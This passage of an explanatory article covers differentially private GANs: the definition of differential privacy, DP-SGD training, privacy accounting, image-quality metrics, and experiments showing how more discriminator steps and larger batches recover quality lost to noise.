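# Differentially private GANs compared with non-private training: privacy, image quality and classification accuracy

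## What is a private image generator, and what is traded for the privacy?

A private image generator is a program that produces artificial images resembling those in a confidential collection, with a mathematical limit on how much its output can reveal about any single picture in it. The limit comes from differential privacy (DP), a formal definition of privacy that engineers usually satisfy by adding random noise during training, which makes the generated images worse. Early private generators used generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which two neural networks train against each other.

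Bie, Kamath and Zhang (2023), in *Private GANs, Revisited*, measured this trade-off on Fashion-MNIST, a standard collection of small clothing pictures in ten categories. They trained a GAN, used it to generate labelled images, trained a classifier on those images alone, and tested the classifier on real pictures. It got 79.5% of the real pictures right when the GAN was trained without privacy, and 74.7% when the GAN was trained with a privacy budget of ε = 9.32. The budget limits leakage, and smaller values mean stronger protection. A classifier trained on real pictures gets 92.5% right. Replacing real images with a GAN's therefore lowers accuracy by 13 percentage points, and making the GAN private lowers it by a further 4.8.

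### Why release a generator

Removing the names from hospital scans before publishing them is a fragile form of anonymisation, according to *How to DP-fy Your Data*, a survey of private synthetic data (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Attackers can link the published records to outside information and identify people again. Images are especially hard to anonymise, since a photograph of a kitchen still shows somebody's home after an editor has blurred every face. Publishing images from an ordinary generator is not a safe alternative either, because generative models sometimes memorise training examples and reproduce them almost unchanged.

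One can instead train a single classifier with differential privacy and release only that. This is generally easier than training a generator, because the classifier has to do only one thing well. But the engineers who build it cannot look through the private images to find errors, filter out bad examples or add labels, and they can use only software that supports private training. Every new task needs another private training run on the same images, which uses more of the privacy budget.

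Private synthetic images avoid most of this. The holder uses the privacy budget once, and afterwards anyone can inspect, label and share the images, and train any number of models on them with ordinary tools. The holder can also withhold the generator and publish only a batch of its images, which gives an attacker less information. The drawback is that the images have to serve purposes that nobody foresaw when the generator was trained. Ponomareva and colleagues cite an interview study in which data experts saw the appeal of wider access but worried that the noise would lead analysts to wrong conclusions.

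### The GAN game

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method. One network, the generator G, turns a list of random numbers z into an image. The other, the discriminator D, takes an image and outputs the probability that it is real. The paper compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Both networks train on a single objective, which the discriminator's updates raise and the generator's updates lower:

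$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is high when the discriminator gives real images a high probability of being real. The second is high when it gives generated images a low one. For any fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

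where $p_{\text{data}}$ and $p_g$ are the distributions of real and generated images. For an image twice as likely among the real pictures as among the generated ones, the best answer is two thirds. If the generator reproduces the real distribution exactly, the best answer is one half for every image. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this is the only optimum of the game, on the assumption that both networks can represent any function. Real networks cannot, so the proof does not promise that training will get there.

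In practice, training alternates between the two networks, with a chosen number of discriminator steps (n_D) before each generator step. Goodfellow and colleagues used one, which takes the least computation. Early in training, the discriminator rejects generated images with near certainty, and the generator's loss term, log(1 − D(G(z))), becomes so flat that the generator gets almost no signal. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore trained the generator to increase log D(G(z)) instead, which has the same end point and gives much stronger gradients at the start.

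The same paper warns that if the generator is trained too long without updating the discriminator, it may turn many values of z into the same image, a failure now known as mode collapse. To produce images of a chosen class, developers give both networks a class label as an extra input. Only the discriminator receives real images during training.

### What ε and δ promise

Differential privacy is a property of a procedure, and a single image or a finished network cannot have it on its own. Here the procedure M is the whole of training: it takes a dataset, makes some random choices and outputs a network. Two datasets are neighbours if one of them contains exactly one image more than the other. In the form that Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, use, M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbouring datasets d and d′ and every set S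 of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(d) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(d') \in S] + \delta$$

The inequality holds in both directions, so no result of training can be much more likely with a given image than without it.

Suppose somebody thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain photograph was in the training set. If we ignore δ, the outputs of training can change the odds by at most a factor of e^ε. At ε = 1 this factor is about 2.7, so their estimate can rise to at most 73.1%. At ε = 10 the factor is about 22,026, and the limit is 99.995%. If they start from a chance of one in a thousand, the limit is 0.27% at ε = 1 and 95.7% at ε = 10.

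By this arithmetic, a budget of 10 permits near certainty, yet Ponomareva and colleagues describe values below 10 as reasonable and values below 1 as strong. The argument for the higher figure is that the definition is pessimistic, since it covers an attacker who has unlimited computing power and already has every other image in the dataset. Abadi and colleagues also allow for an attacker who knows the training method, has the finished network and controls some or all of the remaining data. Few real attackers are in that position, so the ceiling at ε = 10 bounds the worst case and is a poor guide to what a typical attacker would learn. A data holder who wants the formula itself to provide the protection still needs a much smaller ε.

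The second parameter, δ, is a small allowance for outcomes in which the ε bound fails. It has to stay below 1/N, where N is the number of training images, because the definition alone does not rule out publishing training images. For example, a procedure that uses its training data only to publish each image in full with probability δ satisfies the definition with ε = 0. With 60,000 images and δ = 10⁻⁵, it would expose at least one image in about 45% of runs. The training methods described below do not fail in this way. Gong, Li and colleagues (2025) observe in *DPImageBench*, a benchmark of private image generators, that many papers use 10⁻⁵ regardless of dataset size. The benchmark instead sets δ to 1/(N log N), which is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ for 55,000 training images if the logarithm is natural.

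The strength of the guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. Most research on images protects one image at a time, which suits a collection where each person contributed one picture. If a person contributed two, an ε of 1 per image becomes roughly 2 for that person, and the protection weakens further with every additional picture. Some papers define neighbouring datasets by replacing an image, while others add or remove one. A guarantee for replacement is about twice as strong at the same ε, so two privacy budgets are comparable only if they use the same definition.

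### How noise enters training

The standard way to train a network with this guarantee is DP-SGD, a modified form of gradient descent. Ordinary training takes a random batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction in which to change the network's parameters), averages it over the batch and takes a small step. Abadi and colleagues changed the procedure as follows:

1. Compute a separate gradient for each example, and clip it: if it is longer than a fixed length C, the clipping norm, shrink it to length C and keep its direction.
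2. Sum the clipped gradients.
3. Add Gaussian noise to the sum, with standard deviation σC in every coordinate. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
4. Divide by the batch size B, and update the parameters with the result.

With g_t(x_i) for the gradient of example x_i at step t, θ for the parameters and η for the step size, the update is

$$\tilde{g}_t = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_i \frac{g_t(x_i)}{\max\left(1, \|g_t(x_i)\|_2 / C\right)} + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\, \tilde{g}_t$$

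The privacy guarantee depends on clipping, which limits the norm of each image's gradient to at most C. Adding or removing an image then changes the sum of the gradients by at most C, and the noise is scaled to mask a change of that size. Without clipping, one unusual image could have an arbitrarily large gradient that no fixed amount of noise would hide.

Clipping distorts the average because it shrinks the largest gradients and leaves the others alone. The noise is added to every coordinate, so its total length grows with the square root of the number of parameters. For example, the discriminator in Bie and colleagues' Fashion-MNIST experiments has 1.72 million parameters. If C and σ were both 1 and the batch size were 128, the clipped gradients would add up to a vector of length 128 at most, while the noise vector would have a length of about 1,300. Training can still make progress if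 the gradients keep pointing roughly the same way, because the noise points in a new random direction at every step and largely cancels out. DP-SGD is also slow, because common software is built to average gradients over a batch and does not easily give access to each example's gradient.

Every step of training uses the private images again, so the privacy loss accumulates. Rules for adding up this loss are called composition theorems. The simplest says that k steps with a loss of ε each have a total loss of at most kε, which is far too pessimistic to be useful for thousands of steps. Random batches reduce the loss per step because any given image is absent from most steps. A better method of calculation can also prove a lower total for the same training run and noise. Abadi and colleagues give the example of 10,000 steps in which each batch holds 1% of the data, with σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵.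 The best earlier theorem put the total at ε ≈ 9.34, while their own method, the moments accountant, puts it at about 1.26.

The privacy budget of 9.32 in the Fashion-MNIST result also comes from the choice of accounting method. Bie and colleagues planned their training for a budget of 10 under one widely used method, and a newer, tighter method gives 9.32 for the same run.

Over the range that Abadi and colleagues' theorem covers, the bound on ε rises in proportion to the share of the data in each batch and to the square root of the number of steps, and it falls in proportion to the noise level σ. Training for four times as many steps therefore uses twice the privacy budget, unless the developer doubles the noise. If the budget and noise level are fixed, training has to stop after a certain number of steps, even if the network has not finished learning.

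Anything computed from the output of a differentially private procedure, without going back to the private data, keeps the same privacy guarantee. This rule is called post-processing. It lets the owner of a private generator draw a million images from it, and lets recipients train any number of classifiers on those images, without weakening the guarantee. The rule also applies inside a GAN. The generator learns about the real images only through the discriminator, so training the discriminator with DP-SGD is enough to make the generator private too.

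### The images used for testing

Researchers compare private generators mainly on small public datasets, which they treat as if they were confidential. The figures in the table come from Gong and colleagues.

| Dataset | Content | Images | Pixels | Colour | Classes | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 70,000 | 28 × 28 | Greyscale | 10 | 10,000 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Clothing, shoes and bags | 70,000 | 28 × 28 | Greyscale | 10 | 10,000 |
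| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles | 60,000 | 32 × 32 | Colour | 10 | 10,000 |
| CelebA | Faces of celebrities | 182,732 | 128 × 128 | Colour | 2 | 19,962 |

*Fashion-MNIST* (2017) presents its dataset as a direct replacement for MNIST, with the same image size, file format and split between training and test images, so a program written for one runs on the other. Fashion-MNIST has 7,000 images in each category. Clothes are harder to classify than digits. The classifiers that Bie and colleagues trained on real images reach 99.2% accuracy on MNIST and 92.5% on Fashion-MNIST.

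A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers and an MNIST digit of 784, because CIFAR-10 pictures are slightly larger and colour triples the amount of data per pixel. CelebA has many labels for each face, but work on private generators commonly uses only gender, which gives the two classes. The resolution of CelebA varies between papers; Bie and colleagues shrank the faces to 32 × 32 pixels, a sixteenth of the area in the table.

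### Two ways to score a generator

The usual measure of image quality is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced. They passed real and generated images through Inception-v3, a network already trained to recognise everyday objects, and recorded the activity of one of its last layers as a list of features for each image. For each of the two sets they then computed the mean m of the features and their covariance matrix C, which describes how the features vary and how they vary together. (This C has nothing to do with the clipping norm.) With the subscript w for the real images, the score is

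$$\text{FID} = \|m - m_w\|_2^2 + \text{Tr}\left(C + C_w - 2(C C_w)^{1/2}\right)$$

For a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the two means plus the squared difference between the two standard deviations. A generator can therefore score badly because its images look wrong on average or because they vary too little, as they do after mode collapse. Lower scores are better, and identical statistics give zero. Real images score slightly above zero because two samples from the same source always differ a little. Bie and colleagues measured a score of 1.5 for real Fashion-MNIST images.

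To test FID, Heusel and colleagues damaged photographs of faces by increasing amounts. They added noise, blurred the pictures, covered parts of them with black rectangles, twisted them and mixed in unrelated images. FID rose steadily with every kind of damage. The Inception Score, an older measure that uses only the generated images, fluctuated, stayed flat or, in the worst case, improved as the damage increased.

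Downstream accuracy measures how useful the generated images are for training a classifier. In Bie and colleagues' version of the test, the generator produces 60,000 labeled images, and a small convolutional network (a standard type of image classifier) trains only on these, not on the private real images. The score is the share of real test images that the network classifies correctly. Because the test images are real, learning the generator's quirks does not improve the score.

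The same loss can look much larger in FID than in downstream accuracy. When Bie and colleagues made their Fashion-MNIST generator private, its FID rose nearly fourfold, from 16.5 to 62.3, while downstream accuracy fell by 4.8 points, from 79.5% to 74.7%. A likely reason is that a classifier needs only the features that separate one kind of garment from another, such as the outline of a boot or a pair of trousers, whereas FID also worsens when images lose texture and detail.

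## How is a GAN trained with differential privacy?

DPGAN, the basic private GAN, has the same two networks as an ordinary GAN and differs only in training its discriminator with DP-SGD. One example is the version that Bie and colleagues ran on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

### The training loop

Before training, the developer chooses the batch size B, the clipping norm C, the noise multiplier σ, the total number of discriminator steps T, and n_D, the number of discriminator steps per generator step. Each discriminator step then goes as follows:

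1. Draw a batch S of real images by including each of the N training images independently with probability q = B/N. The batch holds B images on average, but its size varies from step to step.
2. Generate a batch S̃ of B labelled images.
3. For each real image x with label y, compute the gradient of −log D(x, y) with respect to the discriminator's parameters φ. For each generated image, compute the gradient of −log(1 − D(x̃, ỹ)). Clip every gradient to length C.
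4. Add up all the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise z to the sum, and divide by 2B.
5. Update the discriminator with the result. Bie and colleagues use Adam, an optimiser that scales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients.

The update in step 4 is

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2B}\left(\sum_{(x,y) \in S} \text{clip}_C\big(\nabla_\phi[-\log D(x,y)]\big) + \sum_{(\tilde{x},\tilde{y}) \in \tilde{S}} \text{clip}_C\big(\nabla_\phi[-\log(1-D(\tilde{x},\tilde{y}))]\big) + z\right)$$

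with $z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)$. The divisor stays at 2B even when the batch is larger or smaller than usual, so one extra image cannot rescale the whole sum.

After every n_D discriminator steps, the generator takes one step. It produces a fresh batch, the discriminator scores it, and the generator's parameters move in the direction that raises log D. This step involves no clipping or noise. After T discriminator steps, an accounting program computes ε from T, σ, q and δ. n_D strongly affects the images but is not part of this calculation, because generator steps do not use the real data and so add no privacy loss.

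### Why the generator needs no noise

The generator's update counts as post-processing because it uses only random numbers and the discriminator's parameters. The generated images that the discriminator receives in step 2 also count as post-processing.

The discriminator uses the real images at every training step, and its computations depend on the results of earlier steps. Composition theorems cover this case because they allow each step to use both the private data and all earlier outputs, provided it adds fresh noise. The privacy guarantee therefore applies to the whole sequence of discriminators and generators, and the data holder could publish every intermediate version without raising ε.

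Only the gradients of real images have to be clipped for privacy. Bie and colleagues describe clipping the gradients of generated images as a design choice, since the same amount of noise would be enough without it. But clipping both prevents either half of the sum from dominating the other.

*Differentially Private Releasing via Deep Generative Model* (Zhang, Ji and Wang, 2018) gives two reasons for adding noise only to the discriminator. Adding noise to both networks makes the total privacy loss hard to estimate tightly, and the discriminator is usually simpler and smaller than the generator.

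Any other use of the real images must also count against the privacy budget. Schwabedal, Michel and Riontino (2020) point out in *Differentially Private Generation of Small Images* that this includes using them to set the learning rate schedule or decide when to stop training. A developer who stops when a score computed on the private images is best has used those images again without adding noise.

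### Where the method came from

Several groups tried noisy discriminators in 2017 and 2018. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2018) introduced the name DPGAN in *Differentially Private Generative Adversarial Network*. They used a Wasserstein GAN, in which the discriminator gives each image a score instead of a probability and learns to maximize the gap between the average scores of real and generated images. To keep the scores from growing without limit, this kind of GAN restricts every parameter to a narrow range after each step, here from −0.01 to 0.01. Xie and colleagues proved that limiting the parameters also bounds the gradients, so they added noise in proportion to that bound instead of clipping the gradients.

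On MNIST, the generated digits became blurrier as ε fell. Classifiers trained on 4,000 generated images to tell 0 from 1, 2 from 3 or 4 from 5 were generally less accurate on real digits at lower ε, across values of 11.5, 3.2, 0.96 and 0.72. These ε values are hard to interpret because the proof adds up the privacy loss only over the discriminator steps between two generator steps, not over the whole run.

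Zhang and colleagues also used a Wasserstein GAN, but clipped each gradient as DP-SGD requires. They treated 2% of the images as public and used them for initial training and to choose clipping norms. On MNIST they reported an Inception Score of 8.64 at ε = 4, against 9.05 for a non-private GAN and 9.96 for real digits (higher is better). This would be a small loss, but Schwabedal and colleagues later found that the published code added only an eighth of the noise the stated privacy budget required.

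In *Privacy-Preserving Generative Deep Neural Networks Support Clinical Data Sharing*, Beaulieu-Jones, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained a private GAN to generate medical records instead of images. The training data came from 6,000 participants in a trial of blood-pressure treatment, with two blood-pressure readings and a count of medications at each of 12 visits. Three physicians rated how realistic 100 records looked, without knowing which half were real. At ε = 3.5, the generated records scored 5.18 out of 10 on average and the real ones 5.26, a difference well within chance. Selecting the best saved versions of the generator added 0.5 to ε, for a total of 4. The result shows that the method can work on small tables of numbers, but each record held only 36 values, compared with 784 pixels in an MNIST digit.

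*DP-CGAN* (Torkzadehmahani, Kairouz and Paten, 2020) extended the method to labelled images of all ten digits. Earlier private GANs had usually clipped the combined gradient of the loss on real and generated images, but Torkzadehmahani and colleagues clipped the gradients of the two losses separately, as Bie and colleagues later did. They then trained simple classifiers on the generated digits, tested them on real ones, and measured the area under the ROC curve, which is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect ranking.

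| Training data for the classifier | Logistic regression | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Real digits | 92.17% | 97.60% |
| Non-private GAN | 91.10% | 91.06% |
| Private GAN, separate clipping (ε = 9.6) | 87.57% | 88.16% |
| Private GAN, usual clipping (ε = 9.6) | 83.42% | 83.29% |

Separate clipping recovered more than half of the loss from privacy. Using generated digits instead of real ones lowered the small neural network's accuracy by 6.5 points, and making the generator private lowered it by another 2.9 points.

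### What 450,000 steps cost

Bie and colleagues' basic settings are 60,000 training images, a batch size of 128, σ = 1, C = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. With these settings, a privacy budget of ε = 10 allows 450,000 discriminator steps, which use each image about 960 times. After the first 50,000 steps, ε is already about 2.85.

The probability that a training step produces a given result can depend on whether a certain image is in the dataset. The privacy loss is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability with the image to the probability without it. This loss is random because it depends on the noise drawn in that step, and the losses of successive steps add up. An (ε, δ) guarantee limits how often the total may be large.

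The moments accountant of Abadi and colleagues tracks this total through averages of its exponential. Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, turned the idea into a privacy definition of its own, based on the Rényi divergence between the two distributions of results, P with the image and Q without it:

$$D_\alpha(P \,\|\, Q) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1} \ln \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\left[\left(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right)^{\alpha}\right]$$

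The order α is a number above 1, and a higher order gives more weight to rare, highly revealing results. The divergence must also stay within its bound when P and Q change places. If every step has a divergence of at most r(α), then T steps have at most T·r(α), and the total converts to

$$\varepsilon = T\,r(\alpha) + \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\alpha - 1}$$

Every α gives a valid ε, so the software tries many and reports the smallest.

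The remaining quantity to calculate is r(α), the privacy loss from a single step. Mironov, Talwar and Zhang (2019), in *Rényi Differential Privacy of the Sampled Gaussian Mechanism*, reduced this to a one-dimensional problem. An extra image can shift the sum of gradients by at most C, in a single direction, and the noise is equally strong in all directions. It is therefore enough to compare a normal distribution centred on 0 with a mixture that is centred on 0 with probability 1 − q and on 1 with probability q. This comparison doesn't depend on the number of parameters, so using a larger discriminator doesn't increase the privacy loss.

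They compute the divergence numerically. For a rough answer by hand, one can use a bound that they derive for the main part of it and describe as nearly twice too high. Halving that bound gives r(α) ≈ aα, where

$$a = \tfrac{1}{2}\, q^2 \left(e^{1/\sigma^2} - 1\right) \approx 3.9 \times 10^{-6}$$

for q = 128/60,000 and σ = 1. With the best choice of α, the conversion becomes

$$\varepsilon \approx aT + 2\sqrt{aT \ln(1/\delta)}$$

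For 450,000 steps, aT is 1.76 and ε is about 10.8. For 50,000 steps, ε is about 3.2. The software gives lower values, 10 and 2.85, mainly because it uses a tighter conversion. Because of the square root, early steps add more to ε than later ones, so the first ninth of the run accounts for more than a quarter of the final ε.

The factor q² is the effect of random sampling. If every step used all 60,000 images with σ = 1, r(α) would be exactly α/2. By the same conversion, ε would be about 5.3 after one step and 9.8 after three, nearly the whole privacy budget, which would make the method useless. With sampling, a given image is absent from 468 steps out of 469 on average, and an observer cannot know which ones. This reduces the privacy loss per step by much more than a factor of 469. The loss falls with the square of q because the slight evidence each result gives about the image points in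 both directions and largely cancels.

Rényi accounting gives only an upper bound, and the conversion to ε loses information. In *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy*, Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz (2021) instead compute the distribution of the total privacy loss almost exactly. They approximate the distribution for one step on a fine grid and combine the steps with the fast Fourier transform, a quick way to find the distribution of a sum. Their method gives upper and lower limits for ε that nearly coincide. Bie and colleagues' figure of 9.32 comes from this tighter method. Gopi and colleagues also show that another newer method, based on the central limit theorem, can give an ε well below the true value and so overstate the privacy protection.

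### How large the noise is

A larger discriminator makes the noise vector longer but does not change ε. With 1.72 million parameters and σ = C = 1, the noise vector has a length of about 1,311, or about 5.1 after division by 2 × 128. The averaged gradients, which are the signal, have a length of at most 1 after the same division, so the noise in one step is at least about five times as long as the signal.

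The best case is also rare, because it requires all 256 gradients to point the same way. Gradients from real images raise the discriminator's output and gradients from generated images lower it, so they increasingly cancel as the generator improves and its images become more like the real ones.

Training can still succeed because, over k steps in which the gradient keeps its direction, the signal grows k-fold while the noise grows only by a factor of √k. A signal of length 1 matches the noise after about 26 steps, and a signal of length 0.1 after about 2,600. A run of 450,000 steps is long enough for either, provided the direction stays useful for that long. In a GAN it may not, since every generator step changes the images that the discriminator has to recognise.

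Comparing lengths also overstates the effect of the noise. Along any one direction, including that of the true gradient, the noise in an update has a standard deviation of 1/256, or about 0.004. Its length of 5.1 combines small random movements in 1.72 million directions, many of which probably have little effect on the discriminator's output.

Experiments with networks of different sizes only partly support this. When Bie and colleagues varied the discriminator from about a quarter to 2.2 times its usual size, the results on MNIST hardly changed, and larger discriminators did slightly better. Schwabedal and colleagues, who trained a Wasserstein GAN, got their best images from a medium-sized network and worse ones from larger networks. They suspect this is because gradients are longer when a network has more parameters, so clipping removes more of their length.

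They also found that image quality fell sharply when σ rose above 0.9. On MNIST, the Inception Score levelled off at about 7.2 with σ below 0.9 but reached only about 3 above it, compared with 8.51 for their non-private GAN. They attribute the drop to a signal too weak to guide the optimiser. However, σ alone cannot explain it, because Bie and colleagues obtained good digits at σ = 1 by changing how often the discriminator trains.

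### What clipping distorts

Clipping causes an error that does not average out. Suppose the gradient has only one coordinate, and nine images have a gradient of +1 while a tenth has −12. The true average is −0.3. With a clipping limit of C = 1, the tenth gradient shrinks to −1 and the average becomes +0.8, which has the opposite sign. More steps, or larger batches with the same mix of images, would give a more precise estimate of +0.8 rather than move it toward −0.3.

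In a GAN, the distortion from clipping tends to affect particular images. The gradient of −log D(x, y) contains the factor 1 − D(x, y), which is small for a real image that the discriminator confidently recognises as real and close to 1 for one that it takes for a fake. Without clipping, an image with D = 0.1 has nine times the weight of an image with D = 0.9, other things being equal. If both gradients are longer than C, clipping makes them equally long, which removes much of the extra weight on images the discriminator misjudges and probably affects unusual images most.

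Raising the clipping bound C distorts the gradients less but adds more noise, because the noise has standard deviation σC. Zhang and colleagues describe a good value of C as hard to choose for a GAN, since gradients differ greatly between layers and change in size during training.

Adam makes the clipping bound C easier to choose. If C is smaller than every gradient, clipping shrinks them all to length C, and the signal and the noise are both proportional to C. Adam divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so C cancels out. Schwabedal and colleagues derived this result and tested it on MNIST, where C = 0.1 and C = 1 gave similar scores and C = 100 gave clearly lower ones. In their experiments C = 1 was below the length of every gradient, so clipping kept only the direction of each image's gradient. A small C is therefore a safe default with Adam, although it does not reduce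 the bias from clipping.

Clipping limits an image's influence only if the image affects no gradient but its own. Batch normalisation, a common component of image networks, breaks this condition. It rescales the signals inside a network using their mean and spread across the current batch, so each image alters the gradients of all the others. In a batch of 128 real images, removing one could reverse the other 127 clipped gradients. The sum could change by as much as 255C, while the noise is designed to hide a change of C.

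The discriminator therefore cannot use batch normalisation. The generator could keep it, because its updates are post-processing, but Bie and colleagues removed it from both networks. They also removed it from the non-private GAN they used for comparison, so the reported gap between private and non-private training does not include any loss in performance from removing it.

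## Why do the images get worse, and how much can better training recover?

DPGAN barely works with one discriminator step per generator step, a common ratio for ordinary GANs. Bie and colleagues ran it this way on MNIST at ε = 10 and got an FID of 205.3, against 3.4 for the same networks without privacy. A classifier trained on the private GAN's digits recognised only 40.3% of real ones, against 97.0% for one trained on the non-private GAN's digits. When they took 50 discriminator steps per generator step and changed nothing else, including ε, FID fell to 18.5 and accuracy rose to 93.0%. Most of the damage therefore came from the noise disrupting GAN training, and taking more discriminator steps repaired it.

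### Noise in only one of the two networks

A GAN's two networks have to improve at similar speeds. DPGAN clips and adds noise to every discriminator update but leaves the generator's updates unchanged, so if both networks take equal numbers of steps, the discriminator can't keep up with the generator. Bie and colleagues propose that this imbalance causes the poor images. Once the discriminator's scores no longer separate real images from generated ones, raising an image's score does not make it more realistic.

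Earlier private GANs mostly kept the ratio of discriminator to generator steps used in non-private training. Xie and colleagues took five discriminator steps per generator step, as is usual for a Wasserstein GAN, and Torkzadehmahani and colleagues took one. Neither paper discussed how much this ratio matters.

To check the explanation, Bie and colleagues measured how often the discriminator classified images correctly just before each generator step. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy. Without privacy, accuracy settled at around 60%. With privacy and n_D = 1, it dropped to 50% at the very start and stayed there for all 450,000 steps. The FID was above 200, so perfect generated digits can't explain the 50% accuracy.

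More discriminator steps raised the discriminator's accuracy early in training, but it then declined as the generator improved. It fell below 50% after about 5,000 generator steps with both n_D = 10 and n_D = 50. After that, the generator got worse or improved little.

These measurements show that weak discriminators and bad images occur together, but not which causes the other. In a second, more controlled experiment, Bie and colleagues trained a GAN without privacy for 3,000 generator steps and saved both networks and their optimiser states after 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 steps. From each saved point, they continued training for another 1,000 generator steps, with or without privacy and with different values of n_D. All runs from a given point therefore started with the same well-matched pair of networks.

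When private training used few discriminator steps per generator step (a low n_D), discriminator accuracy fell short of the non-private level and the images deteriorated. At n_D = 50, accuracy stayed close to the non-private run and the images kept improving. So the noise can ruin a working GAN, and enough discriminator steps prevent this. However, the private runs don't have equal privacy, because 1,000 generator steps at n_D = 50 involve 50 times as many private updates as at n_D = 1.

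### Mode collapse

A private GAN with too few discriminator steps per generator step can start well and then decline. In the run with n_D = 10, the digits were best after 50,000 discriminator steps, when ε was about 2.85 and the digits were still varied. By 150,000 steps, many of them had become slight variations of a single image, especially the 6s and 7s. The later training used the remaining privacy budget but made the generator worse, and the final FID was 103.4.

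The formula for the ideal discriminator suggests how this happens. If the generator produces a particular image of a 7 ten times as often as it occurs among real digits, the ideal discriminator gives that image a 1/11 probability of being real, and the generator learns to produce it less often. A noisy discriminator reacts late and may keep giving the image a high score, in which case the generator produces even more of it.

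Non-private GANs also collapse, but Ponomareva and colleagues note that clipping and noise often make the problem worse. The loss of variety is likely to do the most harm to groups that have few examples to begin with. MNIST can't be used to test this because it has roughly equal numbers of each digit. *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects* (2021) examined several kinds of private generator and found that classifiers trained on their output lost more accuracy on minority groups, or lost it less predictably. The effect was stronger with smaller privacy budgets and more unequal groups.

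### How many discriminator steps to take

The privacy budget fixes the number of discriminator steps, here at 450,000, so taking more of them per generator step (a higher n_D) doesn't weaken privacy and only reduces the number of generator steps. The table gives Bie and colleagues' results for MNIST at ε = 10.

| n_D | Generator steps | FID | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450,000 | 205.3 | 11 h 3 min |
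| 10 | 45,000 | 103.4 | 6 h 33 min |
| 50 | 9,000 | 18.5 | 5 h 56 min |
| 100 | 4,500 | 21.0 | 5 h 57 min |
| 200 | 2,250 | 26.6 | 5 h 54 min |

When n_D is above 50, the discriminator guides the generator better, but the generator takes too few steps to benefit before the privacy budget runs out. Setting n_D too high hurts results much less than setting it too low. On Fashion-MNIST, the best value was about 100, which gave an FID of 85.9 and an accuracy of 71.7%.

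Bie and colleagues later found that a 2016 list of practical GAN tips by Chintala and colleagues already included the advice to train the discriminator for more steps when there is noise.

### Larger batches

A larger batch makes each discriminator step more accurate. With a clipping norm of 1, the length of the noise vector after averaging is

$$\frac{\sigma \sqrt{P}}{2B}$$

where P is the number of discriminator parameters. Moving from B = 128 and σ = 1 to B = 2,048 and σ = 4 shortens it from about 5.1 to about 1.3. A gradient of length 0.1 that keeps its direction now matches the accumulated noise after about 160 steps, where the smaller batch needed 2,600.

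Larger batches also use more of the privacy budget per step, because each image is used more often. By the earlier hand approximation for ε, a budget of 10 allows roughly 47,000 steps at B = 2,048 and σ = 4, about a tenth of the 450,000 allowed at B = 128 and σ = 1. The noise averages out in a sixteenth of the steps, so the larger batch still gives a modest net gain. The discriminator can also catch up with a changed generator in fewer steps. Bie and colleagues found that n_D = 5 worked best in this setting and beat their best result with batches of 128 and n_D = 50. In both cases the generator takes about 9,000 steps.

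The best result with large batches came from a higher noise level, σ = 5.6, with 98,000 discriminator steps and n_D = 20. It reached an FID of 13.2 and an accuracy of 94.0%. Training took nearly 17 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 44 minutes for the non-private GAN. Large batches improved the non-private GAN's FID only slightly, from 3.4 to 3.2, which fits the idea that they help the private GAN mainly by reducing the noise.

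Across batch sizes, the best value of n_D was lower with less noise, as the explanation predicts. But for a given batch size, more noise combined with a high n_D tended to give better images, because more noise allows more steps, and the settings with the least noise were not the best.

### Changing the schedule during training

A high n_D wastes steps at the start, when even a weak discriminator can recognise the generator's crude images. Bie and colleagues therefore let n_D grow during training:

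1. Start with n_D = 1.
2. Before each generator step, update a running average of the discriminator's accuracy on generated images.
3. When the average falls to a chosen threshold, 60% or 70%, move to the next value in the series 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, and so on.
4. Wait at least 200 generator steps before moving again, so that the average can adjust.

Accuracy on real images would be a more direct measure, but using it would require additional noise and part of the privacy budget. Accuracy on generated images requires neither, because it counts as post-processing. The table compares the three versions on MNIST.

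| Version | FID, ε = 10 | Accuracy, ε = 10 | FID, ε = 1 | Accuracy, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned n_D, batch of 128 | 18.5 | 93.0% | 111.1 | 76.9% |
| Tuned n_D, larger batch | 13.2 | 94.0% | 106.2 | 67.5% |
| Adaptive n_D, batch of 512 | 12.8 | 95.1% | 52.6 | 81.3% |

At ε = 10, the adaptive schedule adds little to image quality. It lowers FID from 13.2 to 12.8, a smaller difference than the variation between repeated runs. At ε = 1, it halves FID. Larger batches alone were unreliable at ε = 1, where FID had a standard deviation of 64 over three runs and average accuracy fell by more than nine points.

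Together, the changes raise accuracy on MNIST at ε = 10 from 40.3% to 95.1%, close to the non-private GAN's 97.0%. Image quality recovers less fully, and FID is still 3.8 times the non-private value on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

### Other possible explanations

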